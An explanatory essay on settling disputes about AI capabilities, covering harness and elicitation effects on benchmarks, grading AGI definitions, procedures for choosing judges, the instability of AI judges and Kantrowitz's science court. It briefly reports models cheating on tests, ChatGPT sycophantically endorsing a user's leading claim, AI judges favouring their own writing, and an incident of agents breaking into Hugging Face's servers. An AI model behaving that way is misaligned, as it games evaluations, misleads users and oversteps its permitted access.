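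Harnesses matter more in some tests than in others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on one coding test. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded. It had a larger effect on cost, since one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) per solved task in one harness as in another. The parties can't know in advance how much the harness will matter, so they should first decide whether they are arguing about a model or a product. For a model, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing in several harnesses and reporting how far the conclusions change. If the dispute is about a product, the harness is part of what the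 testers are judging.

### A checklist for a decidable question

Before they look for a judge, both sides should be able to sign a page that answers these questions.

- Which system, and which version of it? OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, and a question about misuse could have a different answer for each.
- Which tasks? When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same. The parties should also say whether the test is held out, meaning that the developer can't see the problems before the model is scored.
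- Which harness? The answer should cover the tools, the memory, the prompt and what the testers tell the model about forbidden methods. METR thinks that the prompt and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats.
- How much elicitation? Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a model to show its full ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. The parties should fix the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the budget, and then keep to them. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its September results cost more than $17,000. The policy may simply be out of date, but a party who disliked the score could use the mismatch to reject it.
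- Compared with whom? ARC Prize says that people can solve all of its games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true, because a game is solvable if some people finish it, even if others are slow or give up.
- What is the threshold, and what counts towards it? This is the place to say how to score cheating, broken tasks and partial successes.
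- By what date? A claim about "AI" with no date can never turn out to be false, because its defender can always wait for the next model.
- Who has the burden of proof? A company that advertises an ability can fairly be asked to demonstrate it. Whether a developer must show that a model is safe, or a critic must show that it isn't, is a policy choice. The parties should make that choice openly because it determines who wins when the evidence is weak.
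- What result leaves the question undecided? Examples are a margin of error that straddles the threshold, or signs that the test problems leaked. Without this rule, whoever announces a muddled result first can call it a victory.

### What a result allows each side to claim

Even a well-specified test supports only some of the claims that people base on it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests three steps for checking a claim. The first is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which a test can measure directly, or a construct, such as intelligence, which is too abstract for that. The second is to state the claim exactly, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports it.

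The brief lists five ways evidence can fall short. A test may leave out important cases (content validity) or give results that don't match an established measure of the same thing (criterion validity). It may measure something else, such as skill at taking tests (construct validity). The result may not carry over to other settings (external validity), and people may do harm when they act on it (consequential validity).

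Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To show that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences, testers would need more subjects and some open-ended questions. The claim that it reasons like a graduate in general is largely unsupported, because the test doesn't cover reasoning outside those three sciences. They call their ratings subjective, so opponents could still argue about borderline cases.

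By the same reasoning, Astra's results support the claim that it can learn unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people do, at least with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and notes that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Before a test, each side should write down the narrow claim the result would establish and the broader claim that side would still have to argue for.

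### When the parties disagree about a word

More testing won't help two people who mean different things by AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for such cases. It grades existing definitions on how well they would serve in a public ruling on whether a particular system qualifies. Each definition gets a low, partial or high mark on five criteria:

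- whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the outcome
- whether it requires breadth across different fields, so that nobody can pick favourable tasks afterwards
- whether it states if the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts
- whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing a result

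| A system is AGI if it... | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| does most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| reaches a high enough level of performance and breadth (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
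| matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people (the idea behind ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones does not total the marks, because a total would hide where the definitions differ. A further position, that AGI has no useful single definition, receives only one mark, a low one for testability.

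The paper then tests a popular argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument can succeed if AGI only requires beating people at a chosen set of tasks. But if a system has to match the adult across all ten abilities, the argument failed on the evidence of 2025, because the models had serious gaps in long-term memory. The argument sounds strong because its wording suggests the harder test, while its evidence addresses only the easier one.

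The paper also found that the definition based on learning did not support the argument, since the best entry in a 2025 ARC competition scored only 24%. Astra's results on the newer games have made that evidence out of date. They also suggest that the "high" mark for testability was generous. ARC Prize had said from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it wouldn't prove AGI, so the test could count against a claim that a system is AGI, but even a perfect score couldn't confirm it. Anyone who uses such a test in a dispute should ask beforehand what result would confirm the claim.

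Alongside the marks, Aguilera Briones records who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal and who can change the rule. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why this matters. Under the terms in force from 2019, according to public reports the paper cites, OpenAI itself made the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, on which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights depended. By April 2026 they had made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and cut the link between their remaining payments and technological milestones. They didn't explain why, but opponents in other disputes can also stop making anything depend on the disputed word.

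Aguilera Briones admits that the procedure "cannot be substantively neutral". Its criteria reflect a view of what a public ruling requires, and they would need different weights for another purpose. A definition meant to trigger precautions early, for instance, should tolerate some false alarms. The author also chose the definitions, did all the marking and has a professional interest in the framework's success, and no independent raters have tried it. The defence is that critics can inspect everything, dispute a criterion or mark the definitions again. That is fair, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the marks. Opponents could get more from the procedure by each marking the same definitions separately and comparing the results, because they could then see from the cells where they differ what they are arguing about.

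### Rewriting one claim in full

Suppose a developer claims that "this model can do a software engineer's job" and a sceptic denies it. METR warns against inferring the developer's claim from a long time horizon. Its tasks are self-contained, software can score them, and the people it timed were new to the project. A working engineer knows the code, deals with colleagues and often pursues goals that no program can score. Settling the claim therefore takes at least three questions, and the numbers in them are only examples.

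**Can the model do a day's self-contained work?** On 1 March 2027, an outside tester gives a named version of the model 100 held-out programming tasks, each of which took contracted engineers between six and ten hours. The model runs in the developer's published harness at its highest reasoning setting, with one attempt and up to $200 per task. Cheating counts as failure, and the developer has the burden of proof. The answer is yes if the model completes 60 tasks or more, no if it completes 40 or fewer, and undecided in between. The margin of error on 100 tasks is about ten either way, so a score of 55 wouldn't show that the true success rate is above half.

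If the answer is yes, the sceptic must concede that the model completes a day's worth of well-specified programming more than half the time. If the answer is no, the developer must withdraw the claim about the job, because the model has failed at the job's most easily specified part. An undecided result leaves the claim unproven, and neither side may cite the score as a win.

**Can the model match an engineer who knows the project?** From April to September 2027, 20 companies randomly assign 800 routine change requests, half to the same version of the model, with the same harness and budget, and half to engineers who have worked on the code for at least a year. Reviewers decide whether to accept each change without being told who wrote it. They also guess the author, as a check on the blinding. The gap is the engineers' acceptance rate minus the model's. The answer is yes if the whole 95%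 interval for the gap is below 10 percentage points, no if it is all above 10, and undecided if it includes 10 or if the reviewers guess correctly more than 70% of the time. The developer again has the burden of proof.

Success on self-contained work doesn't guarantee success here. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. If the model succeeds, the sceptic must concede that it handles routine changes about as well as experienced staff, though not that it can decide what to build. If it fails, the developer must concede that success on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to this work. If the result is undecided, neither side may claim to have proved or disproved parity.

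**Do companies hand over the job?** The parties name 30 companies today, each with at least 100 engineers. By 31 December 2028, each company reports to an agreed auditor whether it has filled at least a tenth of its 2026 engineering posts with the model for six months, with people spending less than four hours a week supervising each post. The answer is yes if at least ten have done so, no if at least 21 haven't, and undecided otherwise. The developer has the burden of proof. Companies reorganise more slowly than developers replace their models, so the question has to cover a line of products, including later versions of the model in whatever harness each company uses.

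If the answer is yes, the sceptic must concede that these employers find the product good enough to replace some engineers at its price. That wouldn't show that the product equals an engineer because, as Aguilera Briones notes, a company may replace people simply because a system is cheaper or easier to scale up, even if it doesn't match their abilities. If the answer is no, the developer must concede that the predicted replacement hasn't happened, although companies may have been slow to adopt a capable product. An undecided result would leave both sides where they started on this question. A developer who intends to blame slow adoption should say so now, because then a no wouldn't change the developer's mind about capability. Before they pay for a trial, opponents should look together for a crux, which is a question whose answer would shift at least one side's view on the main dispute.

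### Matching the question to a format

Once the parties have written the question down, it is usually clear what kind it is and which format suits it.

| Kind of question | Example | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable now | Does this version complete at least half of these 100 tasks? | A test under agreed rules, which anyone can check or an outside evaluator runs |
| Measurable later | Will ten of these 30 companies hand over engineering posts by the end of 2028? | A bet or forecast with a fixed date and wording |
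| A matter of weighing evidence | Does the evidence so far suggest that developers could keep control of highly autonomous systems? | A hearing before judges whom both sides accept |
| A matter of definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | An agreed definition for a stated purpose, or separate questions that avoid the word |
| No agreement yet on what the disagreement is | One side says that AI is overhyped and the other that it is out of control | Joint work by the opponents to find a crux |

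## Choosing judges that both sides will accept

Once opponents have agreed on a question, they need a judge to answer it, and each would like one who favors its side. A selection procedure has to stop either side from getting such a judge. It also has to ensure that a judge is chosen, because one side often loses little by waiting. This is true of a developer whose model is already on sale, or of a campaigner when a regulator is holding the model back until there is a verdict.

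### Mutual consent, and how the Kirsch challenge stalled

The simplest procedure is to discuss names until both sides accept one. Neither side can easily complain afterwards about a judge it approved. But each side can veto as many names as it likes, so it can hold out for a friend or reject everybody, giving a plausible reason each time. Every rejection benefits the side that prefers the status quo.

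Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims, offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions against anyone who will match the stake and argue the case before judges. Under its published terms, the two sides agree on two judges who have relevant experience and haven't endorsed either side. Each judge decides alone. If both favour the same side, that side takes the pot, and otherwise the sides split it. Rootclaim will also let the sides agree on a consulting company to pick the judges, after which each side may remove one. The terms set a deadline for each step of the written debate but none for choosing the judges, and they have no provision for what happens if the sides never agree.

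Opposing sides can still agree on judges quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how Rootclaim's founder, Saar Wilf, and a challenger named Peter Miller found judges for a debate on the origin of COVID, which Rootclaim lost. They advertised on the blog's online forum, agreed on two scientists with doctorates in relevant fields, and paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. Miller put his chance of persuading each judge at 80%. If the judges decided independently, he had a 64% chance of winning, a 32% chance of a split and a 4% chance of losing. If they were certain to agree with each other, his chance of losing was 20%. Requiring both judges to agree on a winner therefore protects a nervous challenger, but it also leaves a fair chance that nobody wins.

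Wilf's other large challenge stalled over the choice of judges. Steve Kirsch, a multimillionaire who campaigns against vaccines, had made a similar betting offer, and Wilf accepted it. According to a correction in *Saar Wilf*, an archive of posts from the same blog, Kirsch had not backed out and the two had got past a brief impasse. But in March 2024 Astral Codex Ten reported that they had been "bogged down in judge selection for the past year". A November 2025 newsletter by Kirsch, reposted in Fluoride Information's *The $3.3M debate* (2025), puts the stakes at $3.3 million and implies that judges were by then considering the case, though they had not given a verdict.

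None of these accounts establishes who was to blame for the delay, but the episode weakens Rootclaim's argument that public bets let onlookers tell who is more confident by seeing who will risk money. Anyone who can reject every judge can offer any sum without risking it. The offer is good evidence of confidence only if the procedure will eventually produce a judge even without that person's cooperation. The usual solution is to set a date after which another procedure takes over, such as striking names from a list.

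### Five candidates and two opposed sides

Suppose a developer and a critic must choose one judge from five people. The developer ranks them A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and the critic ranks them in the opposite order.

Under alternate striking, the sides take turns removing a name until one is left. The developer strikes E, the critic strikes A, the developer strikes D, and the critic strikes B. C remains, and would also have remained if the critic had gone first. Neither side can do better, because each can use its two strikes to remove its two worst candidates.

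Shortlisting has only two steps. One side names three of the five candidates, and the other side picks the judge from those three. If the developer draws up the list, it knows the critic will pick its own favorite of the three. The developer therefore includes C, the candidate it likes best among the critic's top three (E, D and C), and fills the other two places with A and B, whom the critic likes less than C. The critic then picks C. If the critic draws up the list instead, it offers C, D and E, and the developer picks C.

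Under veto and ranking, both sides fill in a ballot at the same time. Each side vetoes two names and ranks the other three, and the judge is the person with the lowest total rank among those nobody vetoed. Here the developer vetoes D and E, the critic vetoes A and B, and C is again the only one left. Lying about preferences doesn't help. If the developer vetoed C and E to try to get a better judge, the critic would still veto A and B, leaving D, whom the developer likes less than C.

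When the two sides rank the candidates in opposite orders, all three procedures choose the middle candidate, so the outcome depends on who is on the list. If the developer can replace E with someone it likes even more than A, the order becomes that person, A, B, C, D, and B replaces C as the middle candidate. This is why an arbitration agency usually supplies the list and gives both sides the same information about everybody on it. Striking a name takes no more than a day, so a side that wants to delay will object to the list instead.

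Striking also affects how judges behave, because most of them would like further appointments. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2013) examines how telling the parties about arbitrators' past decisions affects whom the parties select and how impartially the arbitrators then decide. A judge who has found against developers three times in a row can expect the next developer to strike her, which gives her a reason to find for a developer in the fourth case regardless of the evidence. Parties can reduce this pressure by choosing people who don't make a living from judging.

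### How a false ballot changes the result

The two sides seldom disagree about every candidate. A developer and a critic may both want a judge who can read code, answers promptly and charges a reasonable fee. These shared preferences make veto and ranking procedures vulnerable.

Suppose the developer still ranks the five A, B, C, D, E, and the critic agrees except in preferring B to A. If both vote honestly, each vetoes D and E. A and B each get a first and a second place, for a total of 3, so a lottery decides between them.

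Suppose the developer lies and vetoes B instead of D. The critic's honest ballot has already removed D and E, so only A and C remain. A wins easily, and the developer is certain to get its favourite instead of having an even chance. The critic can do the same by vetoing A. If both lie, the judge is C, whom both sides like less than A or B.

de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, tested this case and three others in an experiment that compared veto and ranking with shortlisting, a procedure they developed themselves. They paid each player $1.00 if the group ended up with that player's first choice, 75 cents for the second, 50 for the third, 25 for the fourth and nothing for the last. With those payments, the example looks like this.

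| | Critic votes honestly | Critic vetoes A |
|---|---|---|
| Developer votes honestly | A or B by lottery (87.5 cents each on average) | B (developer 75 cents, critic $1.00) |
| Developer vetoes B | A (developer $1.00, critic 75 cents) | C (50 cents each) |

Each side does best if it alone lies in its vote. If it expects the other side to lie, it does best to vote honestly and accept its second-choice judge. The danger is that both sides lie because each expects the other to vote honestly.

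### What the theory and the laboratory found

If both sides voted honestly under veto and ranking, there would be no candidate whom both preferred to the winner, and neither side would get anyone below the middle of its own list. But de Clippel and colleagues prove that if the parties vote strategically, no procedure with simultaneous ballots can guarantee both properties for every pair of rankings. A guarantee here means that both properties hold in every equilibrium, which is a pair of ballots where neither side would gain by changing its own.

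Taking turns solves the problem. They show that only one selection rule qualifies if the procedure has just two steps and must give good results whichever side goes first, and shortlisting puts that rule into practice. The side that draws up the list still has an advantage when the rankings overlap. In the example where the sides disagree only about A and B, the developer would offer A, D and E, and the critic would have to settle for A. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first gives both sides the same chance of having this advantage. A coin toss also makes sense for alternate striking, because the side that starts could strike the other's favourite.

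The proofs assume that each side knows how the other ranks the candidates. That is reasonable for a union and an employer who have used the same arbitrators for years. In AI, the sides may have to guess, although many plausible judges have made their opinions public. Not knowing the other side's preferences is an advantage under veto and ranking. According to earlier work that de Clippel and colleagues cite, honest voting is an equilibrium if each side considers every possible ranking by the other equally likely.

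Real parties seem to rank arbitrators strategically. Records of public-sector labour disputes in New Jersey from 1985 to 1996 include 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two different cases and neither was selected in between. The employer reversed their order in about a third of these instances. Employers can reverse a ranking for other reasons, so this is only suggestive.

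A laboratory experiment at New York University gives more direct evidence. In it, 158 students played 40 rounds each, 70 using veto and ranking and 88 using shortlisting. Every player could see how both sides ranked the five options. Under veto and ranking, only 50% of ballots were honest when the two rankings were fully opposed, and 26% to 43% were honest when they weren't. Most of the dishonest ballots fitted some strategy. The table counts a result as bad if another option would have suited both players better or if either player got an option below the middle of their list.

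| How the two rankings compare | Bad results, veto and ranking | Bad results, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed on the top two only | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with a compromise both rank second | 12% | 11% |
| A less regular mixture | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every case, though the difference in the third could easily be chance. Its advantage also disappeared with practice when the rankings were completely opposed. Among players who faced that case late in the session, the rates were 11% for veto and ranking and 13% for shortlisting. Practice didn't help veto and ranking in the other cases, as the theory predicts, because two people who understand the trick perfectly can still both try it. The sums were small. When the sides disagreed only about the top two, the pair earned a combined total of about $1.72 a round with shortlisting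 and $1.67 without it.

The third case shows how shortlisting can go wrong. A player who moved first could offer their own favourite and the two options both players liked least, leaving out the compromise. Opponents who cared only about their own payoff would have taken the favourite, but some picked one of the two worst options, which cost both players money. de Clippel and colleagues explain this as retaliation against an offer that looked greedy, because players rarely did it when there was no compromise to leave out. Opponents in a bitter dispute over AI will probably retaliate at least as readily as students who had just met. The side that draws up the list should include an obvious compromise candidate if there is one, even if leaving that candidate out would be the better move in theory.

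### Panels and random draws

International arbitration commonly uses a panel with one judge appointed by each side and a neutral chair. In the example with fully opposed rankings, the developer appoints A and the critic appoints E. If each judge votes for the side that appointed them, the chair alone decides the case. The parties still have to choose the chair, and if they do so by striking names from B, C and D, they again get C but now pay three judges instead of one.

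When people distrust the referee, it still helps to let each side appoint a judge, who can make sure the chair has understood that side's argument and can later confirm that the discussion was fair. A side can abuse this arrangement by appointing an advocate who will lobby the chair in private. It can also stall by not appointing anyone, so arbitration rules usually let an outside body make the appointment after a deadline.

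Drawing judges at random prevents anyone from choosing one to suit the case. The sides agree on a pool of acceptable people, ideally before they have a particular dispute, and draw names when one arises. Once the pool exists, neither side gains from delay, and a side that wanted to win over the judge beforehand would have to win over the whole pool. A side can still cheat by packing the pool with people who favor it.

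Even if both sides pack the pool equally, a random draw can give one of them a majority. Suppose the developer and the critic each nominate four people to a pool of 12, and the other four are neutral. A panel of three will include at least two of the developer's nominees in 52 of the 220 possible draws, or about 24%. The critic has the same chance, so nearly half of all panels would have a majority from one side. Drawing one person from each group of four would avoid this, as would admitting only people whom both sides accept individually. The draw should use a public source of randomness, such as the numbers from a state lottery on a date fixed beforehand, so that the loser can't claim it was rigged.

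### Appointment by an outside authority

If the parties can't be trusted to choose a judge, an outside authority can appoint one. This is the hardest procedure to stall, since the authority can act without either side's consent. A party can still lobby the authority or flood it with objections, and a party that distrusts the authority will distrust the appointee too. Under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. Sidak (2016), in *Economists as Arbitrators*, draws on his experience as a neutral expert on damages in two patent cases under this rule.

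The best-known use of the rule was in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that the implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and each side had its own experts. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating the federal cases, set up a national science panel. A separate selection committee found candidates, and he appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases.

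The plaintiffs' lawyers then objected that one of the four, while serving on the panel, had had financial dealings with a company they were suing. Pointer refused to throw out the report. The complaint was fair under the conflict-of-interest rule that the National Academies apply to their own committees, and requiring panellists to update their disclosures during the work might have prevented it. A second review limited the damage. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, examined the evidence separately and reached much the same conclusion, so the finding no longer depended on the disputed panellist.

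In the World Trade Organization's (WTO) dispute over beef hormones, the appeal body ruled that the choice of experts had made the hearing unfair. Europe banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory duties with the WTO's permission. In 2003 Europe revised the ban, which it said was now based on new risk assessments, and argued that the duties should end. Two of the scientists consulted by the WTO panel hearing the case had taken part in the work of an international committee on food additives that had assessed the same hormones and considered them safe when used properly. Europe disputed that committee's conclusions in its new assessments and objected to both scientists, but the panel consulted them anyway.

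In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body, in *Continued Suspension*, decided that this had compromised the panel's impartiality. The panel could properly ask the two scientists to explain their committee's work, but it had also relied on them to evaluate European studies that criticised that work. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings and said it couldn't determine whether the revised ban was lawful. The ban and the duties stayed in place. The United States and Europe reached a deal on beef imports in 2009, more than five years after the revised ban, without a ruling on the science.

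The same problem will come up in AI, because few people understand frontier models well and many of those who do have already assessed one. An evaluator who wrote a report on a model is an excellent witness about how the tests worked, but she shouldn't also sit on a panel that decides whether a critic of the report is right. The parties can easily separate the two roles by letting the judges question her in front of both sides.

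### The panel that was to verify AGI

Pre-commitment means agreeing to the referee, the rules and the consequences before anyone knows the result. The most prominent AI example is from October 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

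The companies announced that experts would decide, but didn't say how many there would be or who would choose and pay them. They also didn't define AGI or specify a burden of proof, deadline or right of appeal. The full contract may have covered some of this, but outsiders couldn't check.

These gaps would have mattered because the two companies had opposite interests. Microsoft kept receiving payments until the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, so it would have gained from any delay in choosing the experts. OpenAI would have wanted a quick appointment and a definition of AGI that was easy to meet. With no agreed definition, the decision would have depended largely on which experts were chosen. Someone who thinks AGI means learning new tasks as efficiently as people do might have approved GPT-6 Astra, while someone who requires a system to match an educated adult across ten mental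 abilities might not. The companies could have read what each candidate had written about AGI and ranked the candidates in opposite orders.

The panel would now have little to decide, because the April 2026 changes described earlier removed the arrangement's main financial consequences. The companies have not published enough to show whether the contract still includes the clause about the panel. Either way, the panel provides no evidence of how such a body would perform.

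### AI systems as judges

An AI judge could avoid several of these problems. It has no career to protect, it can give a verdict in minutes, and both sides can test it on old disputes beforehand. Once they have agreed on the system, neither side gains from delay. But they still have to agree on which system to use and what instructions to give it, and either choice can affect the verdict.

Leading questions are the most obvious risk. In the newsletter that Fluoride Information reposted, Kirsch asked ChatGPT to confirm that, if the judges were smart, Wilf had lost and could only hope to confuse them. ChatGPT, which had been helping Kirsch with his side of the argument, agreed. Its answer is almost no evidence of what it would have concluded if given a neutral question and both sides' documents.

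Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that linked this bias to a model's ability to recognise text it wrote. A party could exploit the bias by drafting its submission with the same model that will judge it. Other studies Epstein cites found that AI judges can change their verdict when two answers are shown in a different order. The parties can guard against this by running every case twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting only verdicts that stay the same.

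Epstein measured how often an AI judge disagrees with itself. He used records from a simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Each player proposes an action and states its chance of success. A referee converts that chance into a target number, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus a bonus or minus a penalty, reaches the target. Epstein took 378 such actions from nine games, kept the original die rolls, and changed only the referee. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The published rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target, it gave a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

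Outcomes depended most on how much freedom the judge had. When the judge could adjust a number that the rules had already set, running it again changed 2.9% of outcomes for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini. When it set the number from scratch, a rerun changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes about three percentage points more often than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. So for opponents arguing over which model should judge, that choice may matter less than how much freedom the judge gets.

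This instability gives a party that dislikes a ruling a new way to cheat. It can rerun the judge in private and publish only a run that gives the other answer. If a ruling has a 15% chance of changing each time the judge runs, five more runs have a 56% chance of producing the other answer at least once. To prevent this, the parties need to set the number of runs in advance and publish all of them.

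The effect of the harness is less certain. Epstein ran Opus both through a plain request and inside an agent session with its own instructions and tools. With the freer method, 14.6% of outcomes differed between the two setups, but outcomes differed at least as often between repeated runs in the agent session, so the difference may be just noise.

A panel of models from four developers didn't remove the problem either. It changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the fixed rules had produced, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes rose by only eight, so the totals alone make the panel and the rules look nearly interchangeable. But a dispute over a single claim has only one outcome, so if the panel changes it, no opposite change offsets it.

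The models were also poor at signaling uncertainty. Each member of the panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the spread between their answers didn't predict which rulings would change. Parties who want "undecided" as a possible verdict would have to define it themselves, for example as any case in which fewer than nine in ten runs agree.

Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it tests his own organisation's simulation. He claims only to have measured how much rulings vary, since nobody knows which of them were correct. A judge could give the same ruling every time and still be wrong. His results still support a limited use of AI judges. He recommends using fixed rules to score whatever they can cover and stating how much of the final result depends on the judge. If an AI judge controls 15% of a score, for example, replacing it can't change that score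 by more than 15%, although that may be enough to decide a close case.

The parties should also exclude models from any developer with a stake in the verdict, and name the exact version they will use. Committing to an exact version can be hard. Epstein used a preview of Gemini that Google could change at any time, and he says it may be impossible to repeat his experiment exactly. A losing party who wants to check the verdict a year later might find that the model is no longer available, unless the parties chose one they could download and keep.

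## Arguing the case before judges

No single test can settle whether developers could keep control of highly autonomous systems, because the evidence is indirect and people read it differently. Judges can decide such a question after a hearing, in which each side presents its case, questions the other and answers the judges. Scientists and lawyers have designed several kinds of hearing, which differ mainly in who judges and how the sides challenge each other.

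### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed, in the journal *Science*, an institution to judge scientific disputes that affect public policy. Governments usually took such questions to committees of eminent scientists. Kantrowitz thought the people who knew most about a subject had normally taken a position on it, so a committee of them would argue a case while appearing to judge it. Under his proposal, scientists with strong views would act as advocates, and scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had no stake in it, would judge. The judges would rule only on facts, publish their findings and leave policy to elected politicians.

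In 1976 a task force that Kantrowitz chaired for a White House advisory group turned the proposal into a procedure. Each side lists the factual statements its case depends on, and the other side accepts or challenges each one. Accepted statements become agreed findings. The two sides try to reword the rest until they can agree, and any statements still in dispute go to a hearing, where the advocates present evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges then write down what the evidence supports. They can also say that nobody knows yet and suggest an experiment to find out.

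Such a court could rule on a capability claim, but not on whether a model is safe to release, because that is partly a policy choice. Exchanging the lists would be useful even without a hearing, because the parties would learn which facts they already agree on.

### Why Minnesota never held its hearing

The government never ran the experiment that the task force proposed. The best-known attempt to use the idea came in Minnesota, where two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across farmland to carry power from a coal plant in North Dakota to the Minneapolis area. Farmers along the route feared for their health and livestock, and resented having to give up land for electricity that other people would use. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered the two sides a science court on the line's effects on health and safety.

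The farmers wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their fields, and they wanted construction to stop in the meantime. The utilities would discuss only health and safety and refused to stop building. The two sides never agreed on terms, so the hearing didn't take place. The utilities finished the line while state troopers guarded the work, and opponents toppled more than a dozen of its towers.

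Both sides had sensible reasons to refuse the terms. The utilities already had their permits, so a favourable finding would have gained them little and an unfavourable one might have stopped the project. If the judges had found the line harmless, the farmers would have lost their most persuasive public argument and still had the towers on their land. Perpich's offer didn't include a pause in construction, which would have given the utilities a reason to finish the hearing quickly.

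The farmers' demand for a wider agenda also illustrates the main criticism of the science court, that facts and values are hard to separate. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued at the time that many technical controversies are really about values, so a ruling on the facts would not address the real disagreement. Even to determine whether the line harms health, someone must decide which effects count as harm and how strong the evidence must be. Other critics worried that advocates would leave out whatever hurt their case, and that a verdict would make uncertain science look final. On the last point, the task force expected the judges to describe the current state of knowledge, not to discover the truth, but a government in a hurry might overlook the caveats in their ruling.

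### Letting citizens judge

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the science court with different judges. In *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, an Undark interview about her book *Politics and Expertise*, she objects to Kantrowitz's version because she thinks people can't debate the science apart from the policy it is meant to inform, and because she finds a court made up only of scientists elitist.

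Her court would take up a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether to have a strict or a looser COVID lockdown. Scientists would argue for each side and question one another in public, which would show how uncertain their evidence was. A jury of randomly selected citizens would then choose between the policies, and they could take their own political beliefs into account.

Pamuk uses American advice on masks to show what goes wrong without such a court. Early in the pandemic, officials all told the public that masks didn't help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the officials reversed their advice in April 2020, many people didn't trust the new advice. Her interviewer suggested that people who watch scientists disagree may stop listening to any of them. Pamuk agreed that this was a risk, but said the audience would also see what the scientists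 did not dispute. For example, nobody in her hypothetical hearing would claim that vaccines were hugely dangerous.

A randomly selected jury would answer the objection that insiders chose the judges. It would also have suited the Minnesota farmers better, because it could have considered whether to build the line. It is less useful for a disputed capability claim. If a jury voted to delay a model's release, the developer could say that the jurors accepted its evidence but disliked the risk, and the vote wouldn't show whether that was true. Jurors would also face Goldman's problem of judging experts they can't check. Pamuk agrees that her court would need a more scientifically literate public, though not one with doctorates. The verdict would be easier to interpret if jurors recorded their answers to the main factual questions before voting on the policy.

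### The COVID debate

The best-documented recent hearing of this kind was a private debate in 2023–24, in which Saar Wilf of Rootclaim and Peter Miller each staked $100,000 on the origin of COVID. Wilf argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Miller that it had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan market. Their two judges would have suited Kantrowitz. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on mathematical virology. Wilf and Miller had found them on the forum of the blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000.

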